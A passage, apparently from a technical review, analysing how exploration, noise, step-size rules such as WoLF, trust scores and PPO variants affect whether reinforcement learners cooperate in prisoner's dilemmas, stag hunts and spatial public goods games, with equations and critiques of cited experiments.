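In simulations with learning and exploration rates of 0.1, smaller batches led to faster transitions from defection to cooperation, while larger batches kept the players defecting. The formulas assume that exploration is rare but that each batch still contains many exploratory moves, so they do not cover very small batches. They also describe self-play, where both players share a single gap between value estimates. Two separate learners would probably escape defection less often, because a lone stag hunter earns 0 and soon gives up, so both would have to change their preferences at about the same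 time.

### How much of the time Q-learners cooperate

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that random fluctuations in learning increased cooperation among Q-learners playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The learners updated from batches and remembered the previous round.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) asked what happens if such agents never stop exploring. Their Q-learners also remembered one round and had constant learning and exploration rates. Because these agents never settle permanently, Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time the agents spent using cooperative strategies.

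The main contest is between always defecting and win-stay lose-shift, which restores cooperation after a mistake. To dislodge either strategy, random errors must reverse the order of two value estimates in at least one situation, which is easier when the estimates are close. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compared the smallest gap under each strategy. Win-stay lose-shift has the larger one, and should be more stable, when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds

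$$\gamma_c = \frac{2\,(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\epsilon)\left[2(R-P)+\epsilon\,(P+S-R-T)\right]}.$$

When exploration is very rare, this threshold is approximately

$$\frac{(T-R)+(P-S)}{R-P},$$

which is greed plus fear, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Win-stay lose-shift can be an equilibrium at a lower discount factor, because that threshold includes greed but not fear. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5, the strategy is an equilibrium above a discount factor of 0.25, but it becomes more stable than always defecting only above 0.5. The second threshold rises to 0.63 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and to 0.83 at 0.2. The three sets of prisoner's dilemma payoffs compared earlier do not meet this condition at any discount factor below 1, even with very little exploration.

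Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.91 to 0.92 at predicting whether the agents would spend most of their time using cooperative strategies. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, many rounds had one player cooperating and the other defecting, so the formula is better at predicting when mutual defection stops dominating than when both players cooperate most of the time.

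These tests used discount factors of 0.55 to 0.85, and learning and exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2. At lower learning and exploration rates, runs from different starting points could still give different results after 200 million rounds, so the effects of a bad start can last a very long time.

Geng and colleagues also trained Q-learners on the repeated game in which a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 5. Agents that initially preferred defection in every situation learned win-stay lose-shift. Geng and colleagues attribute this change to sampling error, but the exploration rate in these runs fell from 1 to 0.01. The agents therefore acted completely at random at first, and this exploration may also explain part of the result.

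### How exploration changes the outcome

Too little exploration can make Q-learners seem more cooperative than their incentives justify. Geng and colleagues showed this in a single-round prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. More exploration removes the effect, but when the exploration rate is below about 0.29, two identical learners with high enough initial value estimates can keep cooperating most of the time. They rarely try defecting, so its estimated value rises slowly. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, both learners switch to defection and earn almost nothing, which quickly lowers the estimate for defecting again. At an exploration rate of 0.01, cooperation is the preferred action about 99 per cent of the time, although defecting would earn more in every round.

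More exploration can help policy-based learners cooperate in a different game. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a critic and a separate policy. Each policy update maximises a linear approximation of estimated value plus a bonus for randomness, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty acts as a soft trust region.

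For an agent that chooses between cooperating and defecting, let $z$ be the log-odds of cooperating, which is zero when both actions are equally likely. On average, it changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Q(C) - Q(D) - \eta z,$$

where $Q(C)$ and $Q(D)$ are the values of the two actions and $\eta$ is the strength of exploration. The term $-\eta z$ pulls the policy back towards even odds. The learning rate, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, only changes the unit of time. A stronger penalty slows the agents down without changing where they are heading, whereas exploration can change their destination.

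The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. While the environment is prosperous, a cooperator loses 1 and gives the partner 5. If either player defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening each round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no exploration, two players with equal policies gain from cooperating more often only if each already cooperates more than about 48 per cent of the time.

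The table shows the stable probabilities of cooperating in the prosperous environment, calculated from these equations for the four exploration strengths that Geng and colleagues illustrate.

| Exploration strength $\eta$ | Stable probabilities of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 0.13, and nearly 1 |
| 1.5 | Nearly 1 |
| 3 | About 0.52, and nearly 1 |
| 5.5 | About 0.51 |

At an exploration strength of 0.5, about half of the starting policies lead to cooperation. At 1.5, exploration makes learners that usually defect cooperate often enough to pass the point where cooperating is the better choice for them, and their own incentives then bring them close to full cooperation. Stronger exploration can leave them choosing almost at random.

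The benefit depends on this environmental feedback. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the same cost of cooperating, the probability of cooperating settles at $1/(1+e^{1/\eta})$, which is always below one half and is about 0.34 at a strength of $\eta = 1.5$. In that game, exploration makes the agents cooperate by mistake more often but never makes cooperation worthwhile.

Exploration can also make learning converge. Geng and colleagues tested a two-situation version of matching pennies in which learning was chaotic at a discount factor of 0.95. With an exploration strength of 0.1, learning reached the equilibrium from all ten sampled starting policies. The equations describe average updates, so sampling error plays no part in these results. The equations also assume that the critic learns much faster than the policy changes.

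### Why partner selection needs population variance

Differences between agents matter when an agent can keep a good partner and leave a bad one. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies this in a population of policy-gradient learners. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains $b$ if its partner cooperates and $c$ if the agent itself defects. Under a rule called out-for-tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, the learner gets a new partner at random.

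Suppose an episode lasts two rounds. Cooperating in the first round costs $c$ but gives the learner a chance to keep a partner who also cooperated. Such a partner is more cooperative than average, but only if the agents differ. On average, cooperating in the first round raises the next partner's probability of cooperating by exactly the population variance, the variance of cooperation probabilities across the population. The advantage of cooperating, added up over both rounds, is therefore

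$$b\,\operatorname{Var}(x) - 2c,$$

where $x$ is an agent's probability of cooperating. If everyone has the same policy, the variance is zero and the average gradient points towards defection.

With $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, the values Russell and colleagues used in their simulations, the variance must exceed about 0.067. A population in which half the agents cooperate 20 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent has a variance of 0.09, so every agent's average gradient points towards cooperation. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so $b$ must be more than eight times $c$ in a two-round episode. Russell and colleagues state a weaker requirement, that $b$ be more than four times $c$. They also prove that if cooperation is advantageous over two rounds, it is advantageous over longer episodes as well.

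A rule that keeps two agents together only if both defected gives the same advantage over two rounds, because it leaves defectors with worse partners than average. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the average gradient leads the whole population to defect.

Learning can create the necessary variance. In one set of simulations, 1,000 agents started with a policy variance of only 0.05, below the required 0.067. Under out-for-tat, they still formed a cooperating group and a defecting group. In another test, every agent started by cooperating half the time. A high learning rate let random samples push the agents apart, and a cooperating group formed. At low learning rates, the agents closely followed the average gradient, which initially pointed towards defection.

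These agents learned by REINFORCE without a baseline. If all of them cooperate half the time, subtracting the average payoff would roughly halve the variance of a one-round gradient estimate without changing its average direction. With less variance, the agents' policies would spread out more slowly, and this spread is what lets cooperation begin.

In the theory, a population with enough initial variance becomes more cooperative under the average updates, but its agents keep different policies. When sampling error is included, the population can contain groups of near-certain cooperators and near-certain defectors in the long run, so cooperation may not become universal. Partner selection followed a fixed rule that the agents did not learn. The mathematical approximation also becomes less accurate at high learning rates.

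The equations also suggest why the Q-learning results may not carry over to policy gradients. Random changes in a policy are proportional to $x(1-x)$ multiplied by the noise in the parameter update. The factor $x(1-x)$ is 0.25 when an agent cooperates half the time but about 0.01 when it cooperates 1 per cent of the time, so sampling error moves the policy less and less as the agent approaches certain defection. A Q-learner that keeps exploring, by contrast, can still switch its preferred action abruptly. The noise in the policy fades this way because of the logistic parameterisation. When a policy stores its probabilities directly, as in the analysis by Giannou and colleagues, gradient noise can grow near certainty.

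### Different learning rates and added noise

Agents in a population can also remain different from one another without sampling error, as they did in Wolfe and Plotkin's iterated prisoner's dilemma simulations when learning rates varied. When forgiveness collapsed, agents in the population with equal rates were more likely on average to return cooperation, but that population went on to defect. The population with varied rates had a lower average but still contained strong reciprocators.

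Wolfe and Plotkin then gave all the agents the same learning rate but added a small random change to every update. With a standard deviation of 0.01, nearly all agents learned to return cooperation, and their forgiveness settled near the level of generous tit-for-tat. A standard deviation of 0.05 had the same effect but left the policies more spread out. Wolfe and Plotkin added these changes to exact gradients. Estimating a gradient from a sample of partners would also add noise, but they left the effect of that to future work.

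Noise helped isolated pairs far less. Among 1,000 pairs with random starting policies, 98.9 per cent were cooperating in fewer than 5 per cent of rounds by update 1,240. The other 1.1 per cent remained close to full cooperation. In about 1.6 per cent of random pairs, both players start with a degree of reciprocity above one half and so give each other a reason to cooperate. The two shares are similar, which suggests that few pairs, if any, cooperated because of noise.

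The comparison between pairs and populations is not entirely fair, because the pairs had one tenth of the population's learning rate and one tenth of its noise. The pairs needed about ten times as many updates to travel the same distance, and over those updates their random changes would add up to only about a third as much as the population's. Stronger noise might have helped more pairs.

### Why clean updates can also protect defection

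Variance control and trust regions protect agents from bad luck, but they also make it less likely that good luck will move agents out of a bad outcome. The stag hunt used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, shows how strong this effect can be for agents that change their probabilities gradually. Suppose two players each start by hunting stag 30 per cent of the time. After each batch, a player moves towards stag if its partner hunted stag in more than half of the games, moves towards hare if its partner did so in fewer than half, and does not move after a tie. The table gives the chance that both players reach a probability of hunting stag of one half or higher without a step back or a tie.

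| Step | Games per update | Updates needed | Chance of a direct escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 1 in 450 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 1 | 1 in 171,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 1 in 26 million |

Larger batches make misleading samples rarer, and with smaller steps, the learners need several in a row to escape directly. Both changes make escape harder, although indirect routes make the chance of eventual escape higher than the table suggests. The odds are the same for the earlier pair that hunted stag 70 per cent of the time and risked falling back to hare, so a method that makes one of these transitions rare makes the other rare too.

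Extending this conflict to trust regions and variance-reduced policy gradients is an inference. The Q-learning results support it because larger batches kept agents defecting in the stag hunt, and small learning rates combined with little exploration kept outcomes dependent on the starting point. The partner-selection results are more relevant because they concern policy gradients and show that low learning rates suppress useful variance. A direct test would start policy-gradient agents in mutual defection, vary only their update radius or baseline, and count how often they reached cooperation.

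Randomness can also make cooperation harder to sustain once it begins. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the more agents explore, the higher the discount factor must be for win-stay lose-shift to outlast defection. In the game with a changing environment, too much exploration prevents agents from cooperating reliably. Agents that start by defecting may therefore need noise to begin cooperating, then smaller and less noisy updates to continue.

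## Learners that adjust their caution to experience

A fixed step size works poorly for an agent that must first escape defection and then protect cooperation. Such an agent could instead adjust its step size or exploration rate according to how its games are going. "Win or learn fast" uses the agent's own payoff to make this adjustment. Emergent Trust Learning uses a score that rises when other agents seem supportive and falls when they seem harmful.

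### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed the WoLF rule in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* to stop learners from circling an equilibrium without reaching it. An agent takes small steps when it is doing better than expected, because the others will probably change their policies soon, and large steps otherwise.

In the version with a convergence proof, agent 1 first picks a Nash equilibrium of the game. Let $x^e$ be its own probability of choosing the first action in that equilibrium, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two agents' current probabilities. The agent multiplies its usual gradient step by

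$$\ell = \begin{cases}\ell_{\min} & \text{if } J_1(x,y) > J_1(x^e,y),\\ \ell_{\max} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A learner is "winning" if its current policy gets more reward against the partner's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. The rule scales the learner's step without changing its direction.

Bowling (2003) proves in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* that two such agents converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game with two players and two actions, if their steps are infinitesimally small. The rule matters only in those games where plain gradient learners circle a mixed equilibrium, as in matching pennies. There, an agent is winning exactly when its policy is moving away from the equilibrium, so it moves away slowly and comes back fast. Each circuit multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $(\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max})^2$. If the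 large steps are twice the small ones, the distance falls to a quarter, or to a half if only one of the agents uses the rule.

Bowling shows that gradient learners converge in all the other two-by-two games, whatever positive, bounded step sizes they use. These games include the single-round prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is mutual defection, so no rule for adjusting the step size can make the learners cooperate.

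WoLF even speeds up the decline in cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that each cooperate 90 per cent of the time average 2.89 per round, nearly three times the payoff from mutual defection. But always defecting against such a partner would average 4.6, so both agents count as losing and take large steps until they never cooperate. Bowling also considers comparing the agent's payoff with its payoff at the equilibrium, which is 1 here. Both agents would then count as winning and would shift towards defection more slowly. He prefers the first definition of winning because the second can make agents move quickly away from an equilibrium in some other games.

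### How the reference point matters in a stag hunt

The stag hunt has more than one equilibrium, so WoLF agents must choose one as their reference, and that choice can determine the outcome they reach. Suppose two players start by hunting stag with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and adjust these probabilities by 0.01 when winning and 0.05 when losing.

| Reference for both players | First updates | Result |
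|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | (0.59, 0.35), (0.58, 0.40), (0.57, 0.45), (0.56, 0.50) | Both hunt stag |
| Both hunt hare | (0.55, 0.31), (0.50, 0.32), (0.45, 0.32), (0.40, 0.27) | Both hunt hare |

Using stag hunting as the reference makes a player slow to give up on stag and quick to return to it, which enlarges the basin of attraction of cooperation. Using hare hunting has the opposite effect. Neither choice helps when both players start below one half, because both gradients then point towards hare.

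### From the theorem to practical learners

The proof assumes that each agent knows its own payoff table and its partner's exact probabilities. The practical version, WoLF-PHC, needs neither. It learns action values by Q-learning and gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest value. An agent counts as winning if its current policy has a higher estimated value than the average of its past policies, which replaces the equilibrium policy in the comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method needs only the agent's own rewards, the same information as ordinary Q-learning, so it meets the no-communication condition.

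In Bowling's experiments, two WoLF-PHC agents spiralled towards the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors over a million steps, while the same learners without the WoLF rule kept circling. In a grid navigation game with two equilibria, WoLF-PHC agents settled on one of them. The convergence theorem does not cover WoLF-PHC.

Replacing the equilibrium with an average also changes how the rule behaves in the prisoner's dilemma. Once an agent has started to defect more often, its current policy defects more than its average policy and so has a higher value. The agent therefore counts as winning and takes small steps. The practical version moves towards defection more slowly than the theoretical one, but both end up defecting.

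According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), WPL, a successor to WoLF, uses a continuous range of learning rates instead of two and needs considerably less information than the theoretical version of WoLF. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *AWESOME*, extended convergence in self-play to all finite repeated games, with a learner that only has to see the other players' actions. Ratcliffe, Hofmann and Devlin, in *Win or Learn Fast Proximal Policy Optimisation*, found PPO unstable in certain matrix games and added WoLF to it. The combined method learned policies closer to a Nash equilibrium. Their aim was a guaranteed minimum payoff against rational opponents rather than cooperation.

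*Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) provides the strongest recent theory. Each learner tracks its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round. It lowers its learning rate when its regret becomes very negative, meaning that it has earned much more than any single action would have. This keeps one learner from getting far ahead of the others. If all learners use the method, each one's total regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, compared with $T^{1/4}$ for the earlier general method. The guarantee holds for any number of learners, whatever their interests. Each learner must find out what each of its actions would have earned, but does not need to know the others' payoffs.

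In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents do not condition their moves on the past, low regret rules out lasting cooperation. With the payoffs above, every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to an agent's regret, because defecting would have earned at least that much more. An agent with total regret of order $\log T$ can therefore cooperate in only about $\log T$ rounds. The slowdown also never starts, because an agent's regret in this game cannot be negative.

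### Emergent Trust Learning

All these learners judge their policy against an alternative policy of their own. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) introduces Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), which instead gives each agent a score meant to track how others treat it. ETL adds this score, a short-term and a long-term memory, and a variable exploration rate to an existing learner.

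The trust score $T$ lies between −1 and 1. After each step, it changes by

$$\Delta T = w_s\,s - w_d\,d + w_h(\bar T - T),$$

and the agent cuts off any result outside that range. The support signal $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how favourable the outcome was. The dissatisfaction signal $d$, which is never negative, measures harm, risk or unfairness. $\bar T$ is a smoothed long-term value of trust, so the last term pulls the score back towards its history. The three weights set the strength of each influence. Chen and colleagues do not report the weights they used.

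The agent adjusts its exploration rate $\epsilon$ according to the recent variance of trust. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the agent multiplies $\epsilon$ by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. Otherwise it multiplies $\epsilon$ by 0.995, down to a minimum. Exploration therefore rises faster than it falls. It takes 17 unstable steps for $\epsilon$ to rise from 0.1 to at least 0.5, and 324 stable ones to fall back to 0.1. A partner that always defects does not keep exploration high, because trust settles at −1 and stops varying.

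If trust exceeds 0.5 and the current situation has a high enough stability score, the agent chooses an action with probability $1-\epsilon$. Otherwise, it chooses that action with probability $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues do not specify the action in their published formula, but they describe the first case as exploiting cooperative actions.

The next table shows the update's results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, assuming that the action in the rule is cooperation, that $\epsilon$ stays at 0.1 and that the situation always counts as stable. The weights are 0.3 for support, 0.5 for dissatisfaction and 0.2 for history. If the partner cooperates, $s=1$ and $d=0$. If it defects, $s=0$ and $d=1$. $\bar T$ is the average of all trust values so far.

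| Round | Trust before | Chance of cooperating | Partner's move | Long-term trust | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 10% | Cooperates | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 10% | Cooperates | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 90% | Cooperates | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 90% | Defects | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 10% | Cooperates | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 90% | Cooperates | 0.41 | 0.83 |

In round 2, for example, trust falls to $0.3 + 0.2(0.15 - 0.30) = 0.27$. The agent behaves much like a tit-for-tat player that needs two cooperative moves before it cooperates. It punishes the defection in round 4 and forgives it one round later.

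With these numbers, two copies of the agent would probably never start cooperating. Each cooperates only 10 per cent of the time at first, so its partner's trust in it falls by 0.42 on average in the first round. If their initial trust were above 0.5, they would at least start by cooperating. The assumed action rule also behaves oddly when the exploration rate $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, because the agent then cooperates more often with partners it distrusts than with partners it trusts.

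### The experiments

| Environment | Compared with | Runs | Reported result for ETL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource grid | The same learner without trust | 30 | Fewer conflicts and less depletion |
| Four-floor tower | Tabular Q-learning and Monte Carlo control | Not stated | Success rate above 90% almost throughout |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Six fixed strategies | Not stated | Highest success rate |

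In the resource grid, each agent earns only what it collects, and a harvested tile yields little or nothing for a while. ETL agents clashed less often, left fewer tiles exhausted and ended episodes with more resources on the map. This is the best controlled of the three comparisons, because only the trust mechanism differs. But these measures don't record what each agent earned, and agents that harvested less would also leave more behind. Chen and colleagues describe individual returns as competitive but don't plot them.

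The tower has one agent on each of four floors. A platform with four units of food stops at each floor from the top down, and each agent may eat 0, 1 or 2 units. An agent's reward is the amount it eats, or −1 if its hunger reaches a fatal level. One unit each is just enough for everyone to survive. After every round, the agents move to random floors.

ETL kept its success rate above 90 per cent almost from the start, while those of both baselines fluctuated or stagnated. In a second test, all agents had to eat 2 units for the first 200 episodes. The success rate was near zero during that period and passed 90 per cent after about 3,000 episodes.

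Each game in the prisoner's dilemma tournament lasted 500 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. ETL played against always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, a random player and two strategies that switch behaviour after an opening phase. It started afresh in each game. Its success rate was the share of games in which its average payoff was more than 2.5 per round.

No player can pass that threshold against a permanent defector, because its opponents never get more than 1 per round. Against a player that cooperates at random half the time, always defecting averages 3 and passes, while tit-for-tat averages 2.25 and fails. A high success rate can therefore come partly from exploiting the random player. Average payoffs and cooperation rates for each opponent would distinguish exploitation from cooperation. The tournament also had no other learning agent, so it tested ETL as a reactive strategy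 and not as a way for two learners to reach cooperation.

### How much of the cooperation the designer supplies

Chen (2025), in the master's thesis *In Trust We Survive*, described an earlier version of the method with an explicit action rule for the tower. If trust exceeds 0.5 and hunger is below 80 per cent of the fatal level, the agent eats 1 unit. If trust is below −0.3 or hunger is above 80 per cent, it eats 2. It explores only in the remaining cases. The solution to the tower is for each agent to eat 1 unit, so the designer wrote the cooperative outcome into the rule, and the agent only had to learn when to apply it.

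The 2026 paper states the rule more generally, so its code may differ. Still, a success rate that is high from the first episodes looks more like a built-in response than a learned one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the high rate comes from fast convergence from a favourable starting point. The recovery after forced greed is better evidence of adaptation, although trust rising back above the threshold could produce it without any change in the policy.

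The thesis defines support as the share of the food that is left when the platform arrives, and dissatisfaction as hunger above a threshold. If there are 4 units of food and everyone eats 1, the agents on the second, third and fourth floors see 3, 2 and 1 units. Their support signals are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, although everyone above them behaved equally well. Trust in the tower therefore depends partly on which floors an agent is assigned, but random reassignment evens this out over time.

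Chen and colleagues call their agents purely self-interested because the rewards contain no bonus for cooperation. Under the reading used in the table, however, the trust rule also makes an agent cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 5 per round instead of 3.

This also makes the tower baselines a weak test. Q-learning and Monte Carlo control optimise each agent's own reward, and restraint does little to raise that reward in the tower. The four agents eat four units per round in total whether they share equally or the top two take everything, so with random floors each agent averages 1 unit per round in both cases until someone starves. Both baselines also used a fixed exploration rate of 0.1 and had no trust score or memory of earlier rounds. Better comparisons would include a policy-gradient learner with memory, an opponent-shaping method,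 and a hand-written rule under which agents eat 1 unit unless very hungry. If that rule did as well as ETL, the trust score would have added nothing in the tower.

Trust can also emerge without a variable that represents it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Q-learners in the trust game, where one player decides whether to hand part of its money to another. Trust was high when the players had a small learning rate and weighted future rewards heavily. The learning rate was fixed, so it did not respond to the other player's conduct.

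### A trust score and a trust region

The trust score and the trust region share a word but control different things.

| | Trust region | ETL's trust score |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How far the new policy is from the old one | How favourable recent outcomes have been |
| What it limits or changes | The size of one policy update | The next action and the exploration rate |
| Effect of a partner's defection | None on the radius | The score falls |

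In the worked run, a single defection cuts the agent's chance of cooperating from 90 to 10 per cent in one round. A trust region would not prevent this drop, because it limits only changes to the policy. The score is an input to the policy, like tit-for-tat's memory of the last move, so the agent's behaviour can change abruptly while its policy stays the same.

ETL's score isn't quite trust in the everyday sense either. In *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that game-theoretic models often fail to distinguish trust from cooperative behaviour. They treat trust as a shortcut that lets a player monitor its partner less, whereas an ETL agent checks the outcome of every step however high its trust is.

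Some recent methods adapt the trust region, but only to the learner's own statistics. *MARPO* (2025) sets its clipping range from a running average of the KL divergence of past updates. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of language models, adjusts a penalty until the KL divergence of each update falls below a chosen limit. In multi-agent PPO, teammates affect an agent's update through noisy advantage estimates. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this noise can push a probability ratio past the clipping limit, after which that sample no longer pulls it back, but the noise does not change the limit itself. WoLF-PPO comes closest to linking caution to outcomes, since it combines clipping with a learning rate that depends on them, but the agent decides whether it is "winning" by judging its own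 policy.

None of these methods sets the update radius according to a partner's behavior. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, doing so could change only how fast cooperation declines. In the stag hunt it could change the outcome, and the obvious rule, taking small steps when the partner seems cooperative and large steps when it does not, would do harm. If two players start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 of hunting stag, the first faces the less cooperative partner and quickly lowers its probability, while the second slowly raises its own, and both end up hunting hare. Under the opposite rule, the first player lowers its probability slowly while the second raises its own quickly, and both end up hunting stag.

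## Experiments in public goods games and grid worlds

Most of the games described so far had two players and a small payoff table. In 2025, one research group trained PPO and closely related learners in a public goods game with 40,000 agents. Other researchers have used grid worlds, in which agents move around a map and cooperating takes many actions instead of one. In both settings, agents that used clipped updates to maximise only their own rewards mostly failed to cooperate when defecting gave a higher reward.

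### The spatial public goods game

The agents occupy a square lattice of 200 by 200 cells. Its edges wrap around, so every agent has four neighbours. Each agent and its four neighbours form a group, which means that an agent belongs to five groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. In every round, it either cooperates by paying 1 into each of its five groups or defects by paying nothing. Each group's contributions grow by an enhancement factor $r$, and all five members receive an equal share, including the defectors. If $N$ members of a group cooperate, the payoffs from that group are

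$$\frac{rN}{5}-1 \ \text{ for a cooperator} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{rN}{5} \ \text{ for a defector}.$$

A contribution of 1 returns $r/5$ to the agent that made it. Over five groups, a cooperator contributes 5 and gets $r$ back, so cooperating changes its own payoff by $r-5$. The other members of its groups gain $4r$ in total. At $r=4$, a cooperator loses 1 and the others gain 16. If everyone cooperates, each agent earns 15, but a lone defector would earn 16. If everyone defects, they all earn nothing.

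The game is a social dilemma when $r$ is between 1 and 5. Above 5, a player gets a higher payoff by cooperating whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma.

Because the rounds repeat, reciprocity could make cooperation worthwhile even when $r$ is below 5. An agent shares two groups with each neighbour, so at $r=4$ a neighbour's cooperation adds 1.6 to its payoff. With a discount factor of 0.96, an agent would recover what it loses by cooperating if doing so made each of its four neighbours about 16 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. The agents observe their neighbours' last moves, so they could in principle learn to reciprocate.

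### What ordinary PPO learns

In *PPO-ACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary PPO 50 times at each of several enhancement factors $r$ from 3 to 6. Practically all agents defected when $r$ was below 5, and all cooperated when it was above 5. At exactly 5, where both actions have the same payoff, the results were mixed. PPO therefore learned whichever action had the higher payoff in a single round. Full cooperation above 5 does not show that PPO can solve a social dilemma, because cooperating there also gives each agent the higher payoff.

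Two other learning rules produced some cooperation at $r=4$. Under the Fermi rule, an agent is more likely to copy a neighbour the more the neighbour's payoff exceeds its own. About 57 per cent of agents ended up cooperating, in clusters. An agent deep inside a cooperative cluster earns 15 and one deep inside a defecting cluster earns 0, so imitation can spread cooperation even though any single cooperator would gain by defecting. Q-learning settled at around 42 per cent cooperation. But it stayed below 60 per cent even at $r=6$, where cooperating is always better, so much of its cooperation at $r=4$ may reflect poor learning.

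### Learning to cooperate before the dilemma begins

PPO-ACT adds a curriculum in which agents train for 1,000 updates at $r=5$, then continue training the same network for another 9,000 updates at a lower value, usually 4. Each agent's reward is still its own payoff. Every run ended with either all agents cooperating or all defecting. At $r=4$, about 78 per cent of runs ended in cooperation, compared with practically none for ordinary PPO.

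The agents do not seem to have learned reciprocity. At the start of the second stage, Yang and colleagues reset the lattice so that the agents in the upper half had just defected and those in the lower half had just cooperated. After one update, 96.3 per cent of all agents cooperated. More than nine in ten agents in the upper half must therefore have cooperated, even though almost all of them had seen only defecting neighbours. Because this policy is so close to unconditional cooperation, it gives no agent a reason to cooperate.

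A more likely explanation is that the agents had stopped trying defection. When a policy cooperates almost every time, its samples contain few or no defections, and the gradient that would make it defect more often is close to zero. Baumann and colleagues trained two learners in a prisoner's dilemma, and these did go back to defecting once their extra rewards ended, but when the rewards ended, at least one of the two was still defecting in about 1 per cent of games. In the second stage of PPO-ACT, a stronger bonus for random exploration also made cooperation harder to maintain, as this explanation would predict.

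Success also depended on chance. About 62 per cent of runs ended in cooperation at $r=3$, but only about 40 per cent did at $r=3.2$, where defecting is slightly less tempting. In one run at $r=3$, every agent cooperated from the second to the fifth update of the second stage, but all were defecting by the 27th.

### Rewards that favour cooperators

The group's other three methods change the reward. In each case, simple arithmetic on the new reward explains most of the increase in cooperation.

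Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TUC-PPO*, added a team reward that only cooperators receive. For a cooperator with $n$ cooperating neighbours, it is $r(n+1)/5-1$. The algorithm mixes this with the agent's own payoff and gives the team reward a weight of at least one half as long as both rewards have positive totals. With equal weights, cooperating changes an agent's reward by

$$\tfrac12(r-5)+\tfrac12\left(\frac{r(n+1)}{5}-1\right).$$

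This is positive when $r$ is above 3 if all four neighbours cooperate, and above 3.75 if two do. The measured switch to cooperation fell between these values. About 12 per cent of runs ended in cooperation at $r=3.3$, 58 per cent at 3.4, 86 per cent at 3.5 and 98 per cent at 3.6. The paper's text claims full cooperation from 3.3 onwards, but its own confidence intervals do not support this.

TUC-PPO also has a constraint that penalises the learner when the average team reward falls below 0.5. As published, the penalty depends only on rewards already collected, so it appears to have no gradient with respect to the policy. The added reward is therefore the more likely cause of the cooperation.

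*GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO first developed to train language models in mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several actions in the same situation and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average, so it needs no learned critic. It clips updates as PPO does and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

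The "global cooperation constraint" in GRPO-GCC is actually a bonus. If a share $g$ of the whole population cooperates, each cooperator's payoff is multiplied by $1+g(1-g)$. The bonus is largest, at 25 per cent, when half the population cooperates, and is zero when everyone or no one does.

Suppose each agent's neighbours cooperate at the same rate as the population. Cooperators and defectors then earn the same when

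$$\big(r(1+4g)-5\big)\big(1+g(1-g)\big)=4rg.$$

Defecting yields a higher payoff when the share of cooperators is above this rate, and cooperating does when the share is slightly below it, so the population should settle at this rate. The predictions closely match the runs that Yang and colleagues describe.

| Enhancement factor | Predicted cooperation | Reported cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 85% | About 85% |
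| 4.0 | 92% | Over 90% |
| 4.6 | 98% | About 98% |

The equation also explains why cooperation begins at about $r=3.6$. An untrained network chooses more or less at random, so about half the agents cooperate at first. With half cooperating, the payoff from cooperating is slightly higher than from defecting at $r=3.6$ and slightly lower at $r=3.5$. However, the paper's table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the cooperation rate of 5 to 22 per cent at $r=3.6$ and 41 to 67 per cent at $r=4$, much lower than the rates in its text.

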